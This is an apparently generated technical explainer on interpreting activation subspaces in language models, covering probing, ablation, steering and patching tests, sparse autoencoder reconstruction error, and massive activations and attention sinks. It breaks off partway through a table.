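# Interpreting unexplained internal activation subspaces in language models

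## Activations, subspaces and the ways to test what they do

A large language model is a program that predicts text by converting its input into long lists of numbers, transforming those lists through dozens of stages, and converting the last of them into a probability for every possible next piece of text. The lists in between are the model's activations. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record and overwrite these numbers, but nobody can say what most of them stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into human-readable source code.

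Researchers often find subspaces of a model's activations that matter to its output, or that recur across inputs, without knowing what those subspaces do. Finding out requires experiments, which can go wrong in well-known ways.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and that vector is the starting activation at the token's position. A stack of layers then processes it; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as two additions:

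x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The vector at a position is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means its value at one layer and one token position. An activation has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. Applying the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer gives a rough reading of that activation in words, a method called the logit lens.

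Layers communicate only through this stream, so it is crowded. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain another 100. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix that responds to some directions more than to others, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it.

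The stream is more complicated than this additive design suggests. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, that vector is still in the sum at layer 30, but every layer in between has applied non-linear functions to a changed input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that the architecture alone gives no reason to trust the logit lens, or any method that adds vectors to the stream. Such methods often work to some extent, but the evidence for that has to come from their results.

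### Directions, subspaces and superposition

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a line through the origin of that space. If v is a vector of length one along the line, the dot product v·h measures how far the activation h extends along it. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions; for example, two different directions define a plane. Any activation splits into a part inside a given subspace, written Ph, and a remainder at right angles to it, h − Ph. *Talking Heads* describes how models place features in small subspaces that later layers read. One of these, in the early OpenAI model GPT-2, has only three dimensions. Many researchers also use "subspace" loosely for any singled-out part of activation space, and some of these, including the J-space, are not subspaces in the strict sense.

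Why directions, when the individual numbers are right there to look at? One could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different numbers. So nothing in this design singles out coordinate 417 as a meaningful unit. Researchers have to look for meaningful directions, and the usual guide is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a model stores each feature of its input (that the text is in French, say, or that the sentence is a question) as a direction. In symbols, an activation is a weighted sum

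h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction for feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present.

The linear representation hypothesis is a useful guide, but it can mean different things. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week, are evidence against the strong version. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it claims only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to cover a single model, layer, feature and set of texts. Their best illustration is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white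 stone was right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against linear storage. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readout instead classified the stone as "mine" or "yours", so the model had stored the information linearly, but by whose stone it was rather than by color.

Possible features also far outnumber dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents the extra features by using directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two in overlapping directions.

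The price of overlap is interference. Suppose a later layer measures feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with some readout vector bᵢ. What it gets is

z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

and every term except the i-th is noise from another feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room this takes. If at most k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions on the order of k² log m is enough to read every feature this way, and nearly that many are necessary. Because m enters only through its logarithm, the number of features a model could store grows exponentially with the size of its residual stream. The proof also separates two vectors that people often treat as one. The direction that carries a feature (aᵢ) and the direction that best detects it (bᵢ) can differ, so a researcher who has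 found a good detector has not necessarily found the thing to change.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It computes a long list of coefficients a from the activation x, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per coefficient. Training minimises

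‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The other penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. The outcome is a large dictionary of directions, only a few of them active on any one token, and researchers label each by looking at the texts that activate it. How well this works depends on what one asks of it. In experiments on two open models, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, found that on average 75% of the active dictionary items were not directly interpretable from the text at hand.

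### Four kinds of test

There are four common ways to test what a candidate subspace does, and roughly speaking, each supports a stronger conclusion than the one before.

Probing is the weakest test, because it only looks for correlation. A researcher collects activations, labels them (French or not French), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* calls these the formation and the use of a representation, and in practice the two don't always occur together. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an item's parent category can be read from activations, and whether the directions found that way control the words a model predicts. In Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the category was often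 reasonably readable, but the directions had only weak control over the predicted words.

High accuracy can also come from the classifier. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed the usual check. It gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracts that probe's accuracy from the real probe's. Hewitt and Liang called the difference selectivity, and a probe with low selectivity is mostly memorising.

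The choice of what to randomise depends on which shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position controls for this, and all 50 main probes still beat the shuffled version.

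A blunter control is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, ran film-review sentences through BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe still predicted whether the reviews were positive with better than trivial accuracy. A failed probe is no more decisive than a successful one. As the Othello case shows, it rules out little beyond a linear readout of that label at that layer.

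Ablation tests whether a model uses a direction or subspace by removing it from the activation h and checking whether performance drops. For a unit direction v the operation is h → h − (v·h)v, and for a subspace it is h → h − Ph, where P is the projection onto the subspace. Some researchers replace the removed component with its average value instead of zero, since later layers may never normally receive zero. If the model can no longer do a task, the subspace was probably contributing to it. But removing almost anything from an activation does some harm, so the result should be compared with ablating a random subspace of the same dimension, ideally one whose removal takes away the same amount of the activation. An ablation that does no damage doesn't show that the subspace was unused, because networks often have several routes to the same output, and when one is removed another may compensate.

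Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. The best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up made the model bring the bridge into its answers. An effect this specific is harder to get by accident than general damage, which is why steering ranks above ablation, though the ranking is loose. Steering shows that moving the activation along v can produce a behaviour, but the model may never move it that way on its own.

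Adding a long enough vector in any direction will disturb the output, so the control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and token positions, over a range of strengths. This control can be too weak, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction and may have little effect on later layers. The direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control.

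Patching replaces the contents of a subspace with contents the model produced itself. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, records both activations, and builds a hybrid:

h_new = (h_base − P h_base) + P h_source

If patching a subspace changes the output in the same way as changing one feature of the input, the subspace plausibly carries information about that feature. Swapping, a related test, exchanges the amounts of two concepts within a single activation and leaves everything orthogonal to them unchanged. Patching is the strongest of the four tests because it lets researchers predict a particular new output, whereas ablation lets them predict only that something will get worse. Patching can still produce the predicted output for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway the model was not using.

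Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use a good control to test whether their division of GPT-2's residual stream into subspaces is a natural one. They divided the stream by an automatic method and patched each subspace in turn, using five pieces of information that earlier work had already traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous token. If the division was natural, most of the effect should fall in one or a few subspaces. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 when a single subspace accounts for all of it. Their division averaged 0.71. That score would be hard to interpret without the control, a random division into subspaces of the same sizes, which averaged 0.21.

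None of this needs much computing. *Dead Salmons* notes that a random rotation of the residual stream or a shuffled set of labels takes at most one run of the model, and that 20 such comparisons are enough for a result to reach the conventional 5% significance threshold.

### A share of variance is not a share of influence

Researchers often describe a subspace by how much of the variance in a model's activations it accounts for. This is a natural way to measure the subspace's size, but a small calculation shows that it is a poor measure of importance.

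Measuring an activation alone can't show how much a subspace contributes to a later layer's result, because the contribution also depends on the layer's weights. Suppose an activation h has length one and 7% of its squared length lies in a subspace S. (Over many activations, measured from their average, the share of squared length becomes the share of variance.) The coordinate of h in S is √0.07, about 0.265, and its coordinate outside S is √0.93, about 0.964. If a later layer multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1, then adds them, S contributes 2.65 to the result and the rest contributes about 0.10. S then supplies about 96% of the result, despite holding only 7% of the squared length. If the two weights were exchanged, S would supply about 0.3%.

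Real models show gaps of this kind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. The smaller part, which lies in what they call the J-space, held a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping one concept for another along this part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the larger part.

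They had rescaled every change to the same magnitude, which is the right control for comparing effects per unit of length. But a subspace's share of the effect in ordinary use also depends on its natural size. In the calculation above, S is 100 times as potent per unit as the rest (10 against 0.1), which is the ratio an equal-strength test measures, but at its natural size it contributes only about 27 times as much.

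### What "unexplained" can mean

People call a subspace unexplained in at least three situations, and they need different experiments.

- Its effect is unknown. Researchers have located the subspace, perhaps because it is unusually large or because a probe picked it out, but nobody has established what changes in the output when it changes.
- Its effect is known and its role is not. Removing the subspace makes the model worse at arithmetic, say. It might hold one of the numbers or a running total, or it might only mark that the text is a sum. Ablation cannot choose between these, while patching between well-chosen inputs sometimes can.
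- Its role has a name and its mechanism is missing. There is good evidence that the subspace holds the running total, but nobody knows which parts of which layers compute the total and write it there, or which later ones read it and what they do with it.

Researchers can answer one of these questions without answering the next. Much of the disagreement about what they have "found" inside a model comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

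### Structure without a specification

The people who build a language model choose its architecture, its training text and the quantity that training minimises, but they don't choose what each direction in the residual stream will stand for, so there is no documentation of what the directions mean. Training adjusts billions of weights to improve predictions, and any internal organisation that helps with this may form along the way. Internal organisation that nobody designed or directly trained for is called emergent structure.

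Labeling an emergent subspace differs from reverse-engineering a program because no one specified what the subspace means. A compiled program comes from source code in which a programmer gave each variable a meaning, so a reverse engineer who labels a variable "account balance" is either right or wrong about that meaning. A researcher who labels a subspace "running total" can only test whether the label predicts what happens when the subspace changes.

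Researchers use toy models because, unlike with most models, they know what the true features are. Huang and Hahn first tried their method on a small network into which they had built two groups of 20 features, and they could see directly that it recovered the two groups. They had no list of true features for GPT-2, so they relied on what earlier experiments had established about the model, which is itself a set of interpretations.

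Without a specification, more than one interpretation can pass every test run so far. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the field's deepest statistical problem, worse than small samples or missing controls, because more data of the same kind does not remove it. Resolving it requires a new intervention for which the remaining interpretations predict different results. Until someone finds one, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

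## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x is only approximate. The SAE error is the difference between them,

e = x − x̂

Researchers also call the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) dark matter, and most had focused on reducing it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what it contains. They were following up an OpenAI finding that the error falls as SAEs get larger but seems to level off above zero. If it does level off, SAEs of any size will miss some of what a model computes with.

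### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied 329 SAEs that other groups had published for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To compare SAE sizes, they used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the SAEs have between about 16,000 and about a million dictionary items, called latents. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest.

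One regression predicts the error vector with a linear map,

e ≈ Bx + c

and another predicts only its squared length, ‖e‖², from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The score for both is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for.

According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) can be predicted. Across all the results, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector and from 0.70 to 0.95 for the squared norm. The error vector was harder to predict when the SAE had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the figure of about half is an average over coordinates that weights each one equally, however much it varies, so it is not the share of the error's total variance.

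Neither shrinkage alone nor token identity explains why the regression can predict SAE error. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs. If this were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, giving a cosine similarity of 1, but the measured similarity was only about 0.5. Except in the first few layers, token identity predicted the error's length much worse than the activation did, so the regression was not just detecting which tokens are hard to reconstruct.

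### Why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a constant, which was the same for all tokens. This worked well for SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though less well the further apart the two SAEs were in size. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

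Splitting the error into a linear part, which the regression predicts, and a nonlinear remainder suggests why. As the dictionary grows, the linear error on a given token shrinks while the nonlinear error hardly changes, so the total error stays similar but gets somewhat smaller. This held in the middle layers as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat.

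Engels and colleagues propose a model of activations that would produce this pattern:

x = z₁a₁ + … + zₙaₙ + dense(x)

The sum covers ordinary features, few of them active at once. The last term stands for anything that doesn't fit into a small number of directions, such as noise or features that the model stores nonlinearly. Suppose an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, and learns them imperfectly. Its error is then

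e = zₘ₊₁aₘ₊₁ + … + zₙaₙ + dense(x) + introduced(x)

where introduced(x) is the mistake it makes on the features it has learned. A bigger dictionary takes features out of the sum but leaves the other two terms roughly as they were. On this account the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense(x), and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced(x).

They tested the method on artificial data, using an SAE's reconstructions in place of true activations. They added noise to imitate one term or the other, and their estimates of the two terms tracked the noise with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. The test failed when they replaced the reconstructions with sums of random vectors, so the method seems to depend on features being arranged roughly like an SAE's latents.

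The size of the error may also indicate how familiar the input is. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of how models generalise, reports that SAE errors are often larger for inputs unlike the training data than for familiar ones.

### Three tests of the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error consisted only of features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, larger dictionaries would eventually eliminate it. Engels and colleagues present three pieces of evidence on this, some stronger than others.

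Another test also uses length. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular directions a₁, a₂ and so on, each of length one and each either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ. Its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. Its dot product with the fixed vector p = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, which includes all the features, is the same sum, so a linear regression on the vector can predict its squared length perfectly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction won't be perfect, but it should still be accurate for a vector made of them. For whole activations, it was almost perfect. It was notably less accurate for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features still to be learned.

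They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of one SAE's error, choosing a case where the parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the linear part left 54%. The nonlinear part's latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an interpretability test, in which a language model describes a latent from examples and then predicts from the description where it will be active. Both gaps are small, and even the linear error, supposedly full of ordinary features, stayed more than half unexplained. The interpretability test is also crude. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which SAEs with partly frozen, random weights scored 0.87 on a test of this kind, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

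The remaining experiment measured how each part of the error affects the model's next-word predictions, which get worse when x̂ replaces x while the model runs. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more per unit of size.

### What a good prediction leaves open

A linear map from activation to error shows that the SAE leaves things out systematically, but not what function they serve. If an SAE always output zero, its error would equal the activation x, and the regression would score a perfect 1 without revealing anything about what x represents. In terms of the tests in section 1, the regression is a probe whose label is the error itself.

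Evidence that the error matters comes from experiments that alter it. Some researchers try to rebuild a model's computation as a graph whose nodes are latents, but they have to include the errors as extra, unexplained nodes. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted one such reconstruction. In another, built for an 18-layer model with a relative of the SAE, 39% of the influence from input to output passed through error nodes. That 39% is a share of weighted paths, so it isn't comparable with a share of variance.

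Earlier work discussed by Engels and colleagues found that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random vectors of the same length do. The effect disappeared when researchers replaced the random vectors with differences between two real activations, so it may not be a sign that SAEs drop something unusually important. SAE errors are known to worsen predictions, but what they contribute to any particular task is mostly unknown.

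### Feature hedging

Some of the shortfall comes from how SAEs learn. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature separately, training mixes a little of each missing feature into the latents of features correlated with it.

A small calculation shows why this pays. Suppose feature 1 appears alone on 30% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 10%, and feature 2 never appears alone. Both have strength one and their directions are perpendicular. The SAE has a single latent, which switches on at strength one whenever feature 1 appears. If the latent's direction is exactly that of feature 1, the squared error is 1 on the tokens with both features and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.1. If training adds a fraction t of feature 2 to the direction, the average becomes

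0.3t² + 0.1(1 − t)²

This is lowest at t = 0.25, where it equals 0.075. The latent is now slightly wrong on every token where it is active, but the average reconstruction is better. A stronger penalty on activity doesn't help here, because the mixture doesn't make the latent active more often.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both it and an unmodified copy further. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift along those of the new latents as these take over the missing features. The old latents did shift more along these directions than along random ones. The effect was by far the strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it appeared in every SAE tested, even at 65,536 latents.

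Hedging would count as introduced error in Engels and colleagues' model because it distorts features that the SAE has nominally learned. Adding latents reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption by using nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes general features into it. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they are more prone to hedging.

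### Nested, curved and thinly spread features

SAEs may also be designed to find the wrong kind of object. A standard SAE decides which latents are active in a single step, by comparing the whole activation with all its directions. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE that works sequentially. It picks the best-matching direction, subtracts that direction's contribution, then finds the best match to what is left. It can therefore find a feature that is only detectable after a larger one has been subtracted. On synthetic trees of concepts, it preserved the hierarchy better than existing SAEs, including hierarchical ones. However, its large-scale tests were on models that process images, so they don't show whether it would reduce reconstruction error in a language model.

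A better search may not be enough. When Engels and colleagues applied a related step-by-step method to the fixed dictionaries of Gemma SAEs, the total error fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear error hardly changed. They had more success with the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model, which predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

Some concepts occupy curves instead of single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they handled concepts such as days, colors and years. The SAEs broke these curves into pieces. To represent years, most SAEs learned some latents for the final digit and others for the decade, and they needed many more latents than the curve has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several problems with SAEs, including latents that change from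 one training run to the next and poor steering with a single latent.

An SAE that splits a curve into pieces can still reconstruct it. All the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed explained more than 85% of the variance, and Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent error, since more pieces can give a finer approximation. More pieces need more latents, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates with a toy example in which SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide a single circle into arcs. A latent that covers another arc isn't available for a feature the dictionary still lacks.

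Sparsity can also discard information that the dictionary can express. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations that vary a little along many directions at once. If a total variance of 1 is spread evenly over 100 directions, the typical size along each is 0.1. An SAE that ignores coefficients below 0.3 will lose nearly all of this variance, even if its dictionary contains all 100 directions. This is one form that dense(x) could take. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), even optimal training can leave a feature out of the dictionary and in the error if the feature varies widely while each latent is off.

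### SAEs as probes

If latents are close to the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for probes, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used up to 128 latents, those whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, such as logistic regression, applied to the raw activations.

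In practice, people try several methods and keep the one that does best on held-out data, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final choice. With plenty of clean data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes. The researchers compared the SAE probe directly with logistic regression when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

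One explanation is that ordinary probes have more information to use, because a raw activation contains both what the SAE kept and what it dropped. But the experiment doesn't show that the missing information was in the error. Chanin and colleagues suspect hedging, which would degrade the latents themselves. Training the same probes on the error e would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How much is still missing

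The share of variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE, can make its reconstruction error look far too small. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But a few enormous activation values had put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The SAEs missed 33% of the remaining variance, which was less than 0.05% of the total.

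Across the models measured, standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. The problem is much smaller in the published SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, where the error outside the dominant direction, as a share of variance, was typically only 2–5% larger than the reported figure.

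*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) finds that doubling the number of latents in an SAE's dictionary adds only two or three percentage points of explained variance. Its SAE with about 128,000 latents explained 72.0% of the variance, up from 71.1% with half as much training, so more training might improve it further. Larger dictionaries also needed more varied activations, and repeating the same ones did not substitute for them. Some error that looks permanent may therefore come from too little training.

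Whether any of it is permanent depends on a curve fit. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the standard formula, in which the loss for n latents, k of them active, is

L(n, k) = A(k)n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and B(k) is the floor. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fit the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317). That gives about 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million, with a floor of 18.6%. Shi and colleagues stress that this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and that no theory yet derives it. Some indirect evidence supports a noise-like component. When OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on pure random noise, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for activations from GPT-2. At 0.04, doubling the dictionary reduces the error by less than 3%, which would look much like a floor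 over the range of sizes that are practical to train.

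## Directions that are very large or almost always active

Most large language models produce a few enormous values like those that inflated SAE scores in Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified where these values occur and tested what they do. The "activation" in "massive activation" is a single coordinate, rather than the whole vector as elsewhere.

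In Llama 2 7B, the largest of these values is about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The massive values are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30 of 32. In Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

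### Setting the values to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive values at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model normally. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five benchmarks, where guessing would score roughly 40%.

| Massive values | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
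|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized coordinates did no harm, but this is a weak control because removing a value of 0.2 barely changes the vector. Setting the very large values to their averages is more informative because it keeps their size and removes only their variation between texts, which was already small (about 5% for the largest value in Llama 2 7B). The models performed almost as well after this change, so they must depend on these values as constants, like the b in y = Wx + b.

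A model can therefore need a subspace that carries no information about the text. If Sun and colleagues had only set the values to zero, they could easily have concluded that the two coordinates held essential information about each sentence. Zeroing alone can lead to the same mistake with any subspace whose average is far from zero.

### Attention sinks

The constants matter because of how attention works. An attention layer has many heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position up to and including that one. A function called softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors.

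A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In that case, most of the weight usually goes to the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Suppose the first token scores 2 and ten others score −2 each. The weights are proportional to e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the first token gets about 85%. If its value vector is also short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

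Sun and colleagues (2024) found that attention concentrates on the tokens that have massive activations, starting just after those activations appear. What these tokens add to the attention output is nearly the same at every position and for different inputs, so it acts as another constant. To test this, they trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra token at the start to serve as a sink, and one whose heads each had an additional learned key and value. All three performed equally well, but only the version with the additional keys and values, where the model could store the constant explicitly instead of building it from a token, had no massive activations.

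### Dark signals

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, arrived at attention sinks while looking for something else. Cancedda ranked the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them. The last 5%, which is 256 directions in Llama 2 13B, have so little effect on token scores that the logit lens barely registers them. Cancedda called this subspace dark, and suspected that models use it to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. (It is unrelated to the dark matter of SAE error.)

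Removing the dark subspace after an early layer of Llama 2 13B made predictions much worse. To find out why, Cancedda swapped the components in that subspace between texts, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting them. The swap leaves the first token unchanged, because it is the same marker in every text and later tokens can't influence it. Loss no longer rose sharply with the swap, but it did when Cancedda deleted the components at the first token alone.

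Removing the dark subspace did damage mostly by disrupting the attention sink. The feed-forward network in layer 3 writes a very large vector at the first token, which lies almost entirely in the dark subspace and stays there until the last few layers. When Cancedda kept the dark subspace intact and removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Some tokens after the first also attract steady attention, and from about layer 13 they have unusually large components in the dark subspace. But their activations point in a different direction from the first token's, and Cancedda could not tell whether they are also attention sinks.

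### How the spikes arise

By 2024, researchers had identified a role for these values but did not know the mechanism that produced them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, mainly to the feed-forward networks. Later layers add comparatively little to the same coordinates, so the values persist until the last few layers add nearly equal values of the opposite sign.

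In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network's output at each massive coordinate k is roughly

λₖ(s·h)²

where h is the network's input, s is a direction of length one and λₖ is a large constant. The direction s is nearly the same for all the massive coordinates, so they all spike together and in fixed ratios.

The first token causes a spike because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, and that function moves the vector towards s. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens caused a spike when placed first, but they rarely did so later in a text.

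The formula assumes that the network's non-linear function leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this is roughly true in only one of six models. They propose that a single coordinate of the input is the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894 of the input to the second layer's feed-forward network. In one random sequence of five tokens, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and at most about 1 in absolute value at the others.

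They then gave the network random vectors as input. The output contained massive activations when they moved the vector's largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. Coordinate 894 has this effect because, as it grows, nearly all of the output comes from one column of the network's output matrix, and the entries of that column already have the massive pattern. Mao and colleagues found a trigger coordinate in all six models. In both accounts, an early feed-forward network creates the spikes, and their size grows with the square of the trigger. The accounts differ on whether the trigger is a general direction or a single coordinate, and on what the non-linear function does to it.

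The step from spikes to sinks involves normalisation, which section 1 left out. Before each attention layer, the model rescales the activation to a length of √d, where d is its number of dimensions. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, two of them 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest about 0.2. Its length is about 2,915, and rescaling it to √4,096 = 64 gives about 54.9, −32.9 and 0.004. Any information about the token in the small coordinates is almost gone, and any other token with the same two spikes ends up with nearly the same vector. Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives heads a key that hardly varies between texts, which their queries can learn to match by default.

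### Removing spikes and sinks separately

In trained models, spikes and sinks nearly always occur together, which suggested that one requires the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink column gives the share of heads that put much of their attention on the first token.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest value |
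|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
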